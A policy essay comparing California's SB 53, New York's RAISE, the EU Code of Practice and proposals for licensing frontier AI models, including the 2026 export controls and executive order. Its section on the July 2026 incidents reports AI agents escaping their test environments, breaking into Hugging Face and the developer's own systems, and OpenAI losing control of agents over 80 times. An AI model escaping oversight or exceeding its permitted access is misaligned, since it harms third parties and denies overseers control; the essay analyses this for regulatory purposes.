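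The dates fit this explanation well. In June and early July 2025, New York's legislature passed RAISE, the California group finished its report, Anthropic published its proposal for a transparency law, Wiener expanded SB 53 and the EU published its Code. The last three events happened within four days. The framework duty in these texts could not have come from an existing statute, because no legislature had yet enacted one. Its common source was the companies' own frameworks and the Seoul commitments.

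Shared advisers explain what the three regimes have in common better than why they differ in strength. The EU's drafters also met resistance to requiring outside evaluation. Industry argued that this went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The drafters kept the requirement, with exceptions for models similar to one already considered safe and for providers that can't find a qualified evaluator. One likely reason is that the Code spells out how to meet duties that Article 55 had already made binding. Companies could fight over the Code's details, whereas in California and New York they could still hope to stop the whole bill.

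### Opposition and the governors

The clearest evidence that a governor shaped the outcome comes from New York, where Hochul made the amendment a condition of her signature. In California the link is less direct. After losing one bill to a veto, Wiener based the next on the recommendations of a group that Newsom had appointed, an obvious way to avoid another veto. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

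The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted objections filed in July 2025 by a coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The coalition argued that detailed disclosures would help attackers and tie developers to outdated safeguards. It also opposed letting the attorney general redefine which companies the law covered. The final text drops the demand for "specific detail" and replaces the attorney general's power with a state department's annual recommendations.

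The coalition did not get everything it wanted. It asked for the law to follow a model's risk rather than its developer's size, but legislators kept a revenue threshold and raised it fivefold. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, called the evasion of human control too abstract to regulate, but legislators kept it in. Some amendments matched industry objections. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes, but they mostly went in the direction the industry wanted.

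### How much uncertainty explains

Legislators may also have held back because they did not know what to require. Critics of the working group's draft pointed out that AI auditing had few standards and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. Auditors who apply poor tests could give the public false confidence, and a duty written too early might entrench those tests.

This is a good reason to start with disclosure, but a weaker reason to delete an audit duty that would not have begun until 2030. The committee had delayed the duty to address this problem, and legislators could have repealed it in 2029 if auditors were still not ready. They may have preferred to write the duty later, when they knew more, but Illinois's legislators faced the same uncertainty and kept audits in their bill.

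Uncertainty should also make a legislature want more information, and on some points the final law provides less than the July draft. The draft required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, whereas the final law has them send the state a confidential summary. Security concerns could justify the change, but it leaves researchers outside government with less of the evidence the working group wanted to generate.

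### Lock-in or a common cause

Caroli and Mehta add a second explanation for the most recent changes. After California enacted a less controversial law, RAISE and a Massachusetts bill quickly became more like it, which they suggest "may reflect a 'lock-in effect'". The changes could instead have a common cause. If the same companies oppose the same provisions in every state, legislators will drop those provisions whether or not another state has already done so.

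Timing partly distinguishes the two explanations. New York removed its ban on risky releases and cut its fines after SB 53 became law, which is consistent with lock-in. But California removed its own audit requirement before any state had enacted a law to converge on, so something else must explain that change, and the same cause could have affected New York too.

New York clearly copied California's wording. Similar lobbying could make two laws equally weak, but it would hardly lead both to the same revenue threshold, the same definition of a catastrophe and the same ten topics for a framework. Copying alone does not establish lock-in, because New York's drafters had also borrowed from SB 1047, which never became law, and because matching California's text spares companies the cost of complying with two sets of definitions. Lock-in in the stronger sense would require SB 53 to have made a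 stricter law harder to pass.

New York and Illinois departed from California's text in ways that count against that explanation. New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, a difference Hochul highlighted when she signed the bill. It also dropped whistleblower protections that SB 53 contains, which California's influence cannot explain. Illinois kept audits months after California had enacted a law without them. SB 53 made a lighter text available, but it did not stop another state from going further.

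Records of the negotiations in Albany would show why New York dropped the release ban and the audit better than any comparison of texts. If Hochul's staff or the companies argued that New York must not exceed California, SB 53 was part of the reason. If they objected to the two provisions on their merits, New York might have dropped both even without SB 53. The public record includes the condition Hochul set but not the arguments behind it. From what is known, SB 53 explains New York's wording, while opposition and the governors' power to veto bills explain more of what both states left out.

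Michigan's bill, H.B. 4668, may provide another test. In mid-2026 it still included compulsory audits and was far from final approval. If legislators remove the audits, the reason they cite could help show whether the need to match California or the cost of audits drove the change.

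## How well a self-written standard works

Governments have long required firms to write and follow their own safety plans, for example in food processing, chemical manufacturing and workplace safety. Researchers call this management-based regulation. In a 2003 article of that name, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer compare it with two better-known approaches, which are telling every firm which equipment to use and setting a limit on the harm, such as the amount of a chemical that leaves a chimney. Management-based regulation instead requires each firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them.

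Coglianese and Lazer expect a self-written standard to work best where firms differ too widely for the same equipment to suit them all, and where inspectors cannot enforce a limit on the harm because they cannot measure it. Frontier AI meets both conditions. Developers use different methods and change them often, and no instrument measures the probability that a model will help someone cause a catastrophe.

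But a firm has less reason to plan carefully for harm that would mainly affect other people. The government then has to check the plan or the firm's conduct, even though it chose this approach partly because it knew less than the firm. In 1982 the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a stricter version called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes its own rules, but an agency must approve them and can send weak ones back. Breaking an approved rule is an offence. A compliance group inside the company looks for violations and tells the agency if managers ignore them.

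California and New York leave out the approval step. The EU comes closer to Braithwaite's version, because the AI Office can at least challenge a weak framework afterwards.

### Results in other industries

In the 1990s, fourteen American states began to require factories to plan how they would reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. In a 2007 paper, the economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 factories inside and outside those states. Releases from factories under the laws fell by roughly 30% relative to comparable factories, although the effect faded after about six years. Massachusetts, one of the fourteen, did not even require factories to carry out their plans. The factories reported their own releases, so some of the decline could reflect changes in reporting.

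California has its own precedent, having required employers since 1991 to write and carry out a programme to prevent injuries. A 2012 study by John Mendeloff and colleagues at the research institute RAND tracked injury rates at workplaces after inspections. Where inspectors had cited an employer for failing to do something specific, such as train workers or investigate accidents, injuries fell by more than 20% over the next two years. But only about 5% of inspections led to such a citation. Inspectors more often cited employers just for having no written programme, and those citations brought no comparable improvement.

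Both results suggest that a duty to plan can change what firms do, and RAND's suggests that it helps a great deal if an inspector checks more than the document. The results apply only partly to AI. Injuries and chemical releases are common, so researchers could count them to see whether the plans worked. A catastrophe caused by AI would be rare, so several years without one would be weak evidence that the frameworks had helped.

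### What companies promised before the laws took effect

Researchers can at least grade the frameworks themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria, taken from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, to assess the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

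The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them against a stated limit, reducing them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores.

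| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
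| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

None of the twelve companies committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, usually because they relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Some judged risk relative to what competitors had already released, which would let the whole industry relax its standards.

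The frameworks also had strengths, and companies could have promised considerably more by copying each other's. OpenAI scored 90% for an internal safety group that reviews test results and advises its leaders, and 90% for a board committee that oversees the leaders' decisions. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where that company would score 75%.

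The low marks partly reflect demanding criteria, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, noting that other high-risk industries had decades to develop their practices. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Rankings depend on what the grader counts. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this assessment, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at company conduct more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

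A more basic limit is that the grades measure only whether a commitment exists. A company can earn a good mark for a capability threshold set far too high, or for a promise it doesn't keep. xAI committed in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them.

When a law makes companies keep their promises, the wording of those promises matters more than the average score. A court can decide whether a company tested a model it said it would test, but can do little with a promise to consider a pause "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better suited to improving a company's own risk management than to holding it accountable from outside, the purpose SB 53 has since given them.

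### Whether binding promises become vaguer

A company has a reason to promise less once a state can penalise it for breaking its promises. Anthropic's policy may seem to be an example. The company had presented its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic issued version 3, which removed its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

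The timing alone is weak evidence that the law caused the change. Competition could also explain it, since a company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals. Anthropic had also made the pause commitments in a different document from the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for the statute and published in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues had to choose between the two documents, and they graded the older scaling policy because it was more comprehensive. Their choice supports the argument better than the February revision does, because the document written to satisfy the law contained less than the voluntary one.

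xAI weakened its framework earlier. Its February 2025 version committed the company to have outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI said only that it "may" give vetted outside testers or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. It also dropped the specific capability thresholds in its earlier draft, which Grok 4 had by then exceeded in cybersecurity tests. Newsom did not sign SB 53 until late September, so the Californian duty cannot explain these changes, although the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply that August. Unlike Anthropic, xAI gave no clear justification for weakening its commitments.

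OpenAI's case, however, suggests that a list of compulsory topics backed by a regulator may counteract some of the pressure to be vague. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written in May 2026 for California and the EU, covers the four risks that the EU Code requires every signatory to assess: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It sets three tiers for each risk, with different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category for manipulation.

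Three companies are too few to settle the question, especially since each revised its documents for several reasons. Grading the new compliance documents on SaferAI's 65 criteria would be a fairer test, because it would show whether the binding promises are weaker than the voluntary ones were in 2025.

### The first alleged breach

OpenAI's framework is more specific, and in September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times by not following the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits the company to assess each new model in the four categories and assign a tier in each. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but its published reports on them gave no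 tier in any category.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. OpenAI said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

The dispute depends partly on whether OpenAI assigned tiers and kept them private. If it never assigned them, it appears to have skipped a step it had promised to take, which SB 53 penalises even when the underlying safeguards are good. If it did, the dispute is about whether its reports contain the summaries of catastrophic risk assessments that the law requires.

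OpenAI could answer that it did the same work under other names. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since OpenAI published its finding that Astra had reached the highest threshold in the Preparedness Framework. It is less convincing for loss of control, a risk that The Midas Project says the framework does not assess. OpenAI could point to related dangers that the framework does list, such as models that copy themselves or undermine safeguards, but it would still need to show that it had assessed Astra for them.

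Whatever the complaint's merits, it shows that publishing safety frameworks can work as supporters hoped. A small organisation with no special access compared what a company had promised with what it had released, and found a discrepancy that the company then had to answer in public.

Outsiders could spot missing tiers because OpenAI's model reports are public, but they can't use this method to check promises about what happens inside the company, such as how closely staff monitor a model during tests. The incidents of July 2026 involved an internal failure of this kind.

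### How the July 2026 incidents came to light

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is a model set up to carry out long tasks with little supervision. On 31 July, Anthropic announced that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Meta disclosed a similar breakout around the same time.

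By its own account, which California's attorney general later cited in court, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of the agents only after the victim, Hugging Face, told it about the intrusion days later. OpenAI then chose to make the incident public.

The law played no part in either step. Constantin, citing Politico, wrote that the incident fell outside California's existing rules on disclosure and enforcement. SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents breaking into another company's computers without injuring anyone may meet neither condition.

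A wider definition alone would not have informed the public. Developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The office is due to start publishing information about them in 2027, but only in anonymised, aggregated form. Large developers also send the office summaries of internal risks. These might have mentioned weak test environments, but people outside government cannot tell whether they did.

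On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It proposed extending the law to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. Constantin reported that OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes to the law, and that it was rewriting its own safety rules because of the breakout.

OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident is narrow too, covering conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones. Such an attack could leave a developer unable to supervise its models, but it apparently would not count because no third party's information is at stake. OpenAI separately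 asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls.

### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The next day, Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reported that Bonta's team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

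In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, announcement of the case, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a later passage that describes the suit as an action to enforce consumer protection laws and end a public nuisance.

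Bonta's choice of older laws suggests that SB 53 is limited even in a case that seems to fit it. He claims that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, failed to comply with its own internal policies, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. SB 53 makes companies follow their published frameworks, but an internal policy is enforceable only if it is part of that framework, and the statute offers only a modest fine. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models.

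Bonta's investigation also produced information that the framework duty had not. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are allegations in a case that no court has decided. If they are accurate, even a state with a subpoena had trouble learning what had happened, and without the lawsuit the public would have known of only a handful of incidents.

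No company had paid a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, eleven months after it took effect. That is a short time, since attorneys general often take years over complex cases. But the lack of penalties means nobody yet knows how a court will interpret the duty to comply with a framework, or how precise a promise must be for it to find that a company broke one.

### The Commission's inquiries

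The European Commission began with the same incidents and has also moved cautiously. It added a 38-person enforcement team to the AI Office in the summer. Its first requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 14 October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported them. Officials had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to a statement by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

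The Commission then sent a second round of questions, which both companies had answered by 24 November. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) reported in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the exchange but refused to disclose the number of incidents, so European officials may know considerably more than the public.

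Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not found either company in breach of the AI Act or imposed a fine.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argues that this exemption clearly covers both incidents. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the EU would not police testing as such, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the European market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk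 assessment.

The Act's wording gives some support to each side. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The mention of development would mean little if nothing that happened at that stage could count as a breach. But a company could argue that the duty covers only models already on the market, which would exclude an experimental model. If the exemption prevails, a signatory could write thorough promises about its test environments and the AI Office would have little power to act when one failed.

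### Critics and defenders

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, set out the main objections in a paper arguing that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard. It quotes Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough." The law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and an attorney general's suspicions. ARI also objects that the law sets no minimum for a framework, lets a developer drop a commitment by publishing a new version, and requires no action even if a company finds that a model already in use poses a substantial risk of catastrophe.

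Events in 2026 support the complaint about verification. The attorney general learned of the July attack after it happened, and the allegation about missing tiers came from a nonprofit. ARI reads the statute correctly on discarded commitments, but there are fewer examples of them. Anthropic did drop its pause commitments by issuing a new version of its policy, but that policy was voluntary. ARI preferred New York's RAISE bill, which at the time still included the ban on releasing high-risk models.

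Defenders answer that SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for stronger rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer, presents the law as a response to the dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, between acting too early and waiting too long. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

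Several of the Carnegie report's contributors have an interest in the outcome, so they are not neutral judges of the law they helped to inspire. Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also worked on the 2025 report that first proposed the approach. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor now works at the Californian office that receives developers' incident reports. These ties do not make their argument wrong.

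The argument can be tested against SB 53's record so far. The law has given outsiders frameworks to compare with companies' conduct, and one comparison led to a serious allegation within months. But it added little to public knowledge of the year's most important safety failures. Most of that evidence came from Hugging Face, the companies' own announcements and an investigation under older laws. SB 53 was less than a year old, and officials may have learned more from confidential reports, but legislators in other states and independent researchers cannot use evidence that stays confidential.

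Critics and defenders of SB 53 disagree more about how long to rely on it than about the law itself. ARI calls it a good first step but objects to making it the national standard, partly because Congress would be slow to update it. The Carnegie report says that California should not stop at this law, and that the state needs better ways to evaluate models and a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little human input. The positions on incident reporting have nearly converged. ARI wants a federal agency to be able to change which incidents developers must report, Carnegie wants governments to receive enough information about serious incidents, and OpenAI has asked California to cover unreleased models.

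## Licensing and approval before release

Under SB 53, a developer may release any model that its own framework allows. A licensing law would instead require a public authority to approve each covered model before release. The authority would therefore have to decide how safe a model needs to be, which California and New York leave to the developer.

### How approval works for a drug

American drug regulation has all the parts such a law would need. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its laboratory results and trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may begin after 30 days unless the agency stops it. The company then runs trials, usually in three phases of growing size, and applies for approval with the full data. FDA scientists reanalyse the data, inspect factories and trial sites, and decide whether the drug is safe and effective for the use on its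 label. The agency aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application. If it refuses approval, it must give reasons, and the company can send more evidence or ask for a hearing.

Approval usually comes with conditions, such as warnings on the label or further studies. If new risks appear, the FDA can withdraw the approval after a hearing, and in an emergency the health secretary can suspend it at once.

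Suppose Tarn, the imaginary company with the biological-weapons filter, had to apply for a licence in the same way. It would send the authority its test results, a full description of the filter and evidence that skilled users could not bypass it. The authority would repeat some of the tests on the model. It might let Tarn offer the model from its own servers but forbid it to publish the weights, because Tarn can switch off a model it hosts but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

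A disclosure regulator can do much of its work by checking a document against a list. An approval authority needs a legal standard of safety, the full evidence, staff who can find errors in it, and the power to refuse. It also matters what happens if the authority does nothing. Under a 1938 law, a new-drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market in 1960 and 1961 by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. In 1962, after thalidomide was found to have caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold. An AI law that gave officials 30 days to review a model would need to specify whether the developer could release it if they had not decided by then.

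Approval can also come earlier than release. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss separate approvals for training a model, publishing its weights and offering online access to it. They cite the nuclear regulator, which requires one permit to build a reactor and another licence to run it. A licence that applied only at release would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was still testing them.

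### Why licensing lost ground after 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke licences. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made the academic case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people are using it, and that a model can spread quickly through theft or open publication. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and enforcement measures, of which licensing was one of the stricter options. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a legislative framework centred on a licensing body.

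Legislators later adopted reporting requirements but not licensing, partly because the government changed. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", as CSIS recounts. CSIS also describes a wider change of mood, in which international summits that had first focused on safety turned to investment and adoption. Altman also changed his position, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

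In 2023, the argument for licensing also rested on capabilities that models did not yet have, so legislators had to weigh the immediate burden of a licence against a danger that was only forecast. This changed in April 2026, when Anthropic judged its model Mythos too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release and restricted access to it.

### The June 2026 order

According to CSIS, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett soon said that the administration was considering an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". That would have amounted to licensing. The draft order gave the government up to 90 days with a model. According to Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, the White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the president's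 former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version that cut the period to 30 days.

Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to build a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. The order sets no waiting period before a public release, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

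### Export controls on Anthropic, and a request to OpenAI

Ten days later the government used a different method to force a model off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

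Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials how to get round Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. By its account, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but it still said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

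The controls lasted 18 days. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers began to regain access on 1 July. Lutnick explained that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

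While those controls were still in force, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed its plan at the government's request. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI added that this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

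### Licensing in practice

By late June, commentators were already calling the arrangement licensing. On 29 June the journalist Timothy B. Lee published *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, later made the case at length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and returned to the subject in October in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026). He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. After 12 June every developer knew what could happen to a company that released a model without government approval, and Conner sees this as context for OpenAI's agreement two weeks later.

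OpenAI may also have had other motives, since it had welcomed the order within days of the signing. But the scheme it welcomed gave officials early access, and holding back a public launch went further than the text of the order. Officials had also not yet written the voluntary framework, which was due by 1 August.

Observers with different politics reached similar views. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued that the order had created an involuntary preapproval regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted arbitrarily and after the model was already in use. Compared with drug approval, the order lacked much of what makes up a licensing system.

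| | New drug | Frontier models, June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute on drug approval | Export controls for Anthropic, a request to OpenAI |
| Standard | Safe and effective for the use on the label | None published |
| Time for a decision | Ten-month target for a standard review | None published |
| Reasons | Written | Given orally, by Anthropic's account |
| Challenge | Hearing, then the courts | No right of challenge under the June order |

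Tillipman explains why the pressure may last even if the government never uses export controls again. The leading developers all want federal contracts. An agency can favour bidders that take part in the voluntary scheme, and later make participation a condition of bidding. Federal rules on cloud security began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and were then written into statute.

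The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it when Conner wrote in mid-October. He says basic points remain unknown, including which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether a company that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, so restricting such sharing could end an existing check. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computation or capability, so that developers know whether officials will review their models.

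### Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act

On 3 December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to require licensing by law. As described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system and could block dangerous models. It would rely on independent verification organisations to assess models instead of testing every one itself. States could keep their own stronger laws. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does.

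Schiff had set out his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), pointing to developers losing control of AI agents and to Congress's failure to regulate social media. He also wanted independent monitors inside AI companies. Two other bills introduced or revised around the same time, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, would let the government block a model without requiring a licence for each one. An earlier Senate draft, reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would have let the government block models and also displaced state AI laws.

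The MONITOR Act has little chance of passing in its first form. The Congress in which Schiff introduced it ends in early January, when every unfinished bill lapses, so he would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but the bill would still need either the signature of a president who has formally disclaimed licensing or enough votes to override his veto.

### Capacity and delay

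Officials deciding whether a model is safe would have to rely on indirect tests. The FDA can count side effects in thousands of patients, but nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations considers the definition of a covered model the hardest part of the June order to carry out. The order came with no new money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and left unclear which agencies would do much of the technical work.

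The government already has some of the capacity that licensing would require. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Congress could also charge applicants a fee, which is how the FDA pays for much of its drug review, or rely on private assessors, as Schiff proposes. But CAISI's experience is in measuring what models can do. A licensing agency must also decide how much risk to accept, and no American agency has yet published how much it would accept from AI.

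Delay is a harder problem for AI than for medicines. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a ten-month review of GPT-5.6 would have lasted longer than its time as the company's best model. RANE warns that government limits on releases could let Chinese rivals take the market. Mark and Scher, who favour approval before release, accept that ordinary federal rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

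The 2026 interventions were much quicker. Twelve days passed between GPT-5.6's preview and its reported clearance, and selected partners could use it in the meantime. But the officials involved were concerned mainly with cyberattacks and did not have to publish a decision that could withstand a court challenge. A wider review with a reasoned decision would take longer. Congress could shorten it by setting a deadline, but if models could be released automatically once the deadline passed, an understaffed authority would approve many of them by default, as the FDA could before 1962.

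### Incumbents and arbitrary power

Licensing costs small companies a larger share of their revenue than it costs large ones. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new-drug application, not counting what the applicant spends on lawyers and trials. A $4 million fee for an AI licence would be 0.8% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, but 0.02% for Tarn, which takes in $20 billion. Companies that publish their models' weights would also be unable to meet a licence condition that required them to monitor users or switch a model off. Such concerns contributed to suspicion of OpenAI's motives in 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that established companies might capture the regulator.

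Legislators can reduce the effect but not remove it. They can waive fees for small applicants, as the FDA does for some, and require licences only for the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train. The present arrangement also favours some customers, because businesses that officials accept as trusted partners get a new model before their competitors.

Licensing would also give the executive leverage over companies that depend on its approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that officials could use this leverage to extract concessions, including limits on a model's output. It compares this with the Chinese government's veto over AI products. In Conner's example, officials acting under secret rules could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

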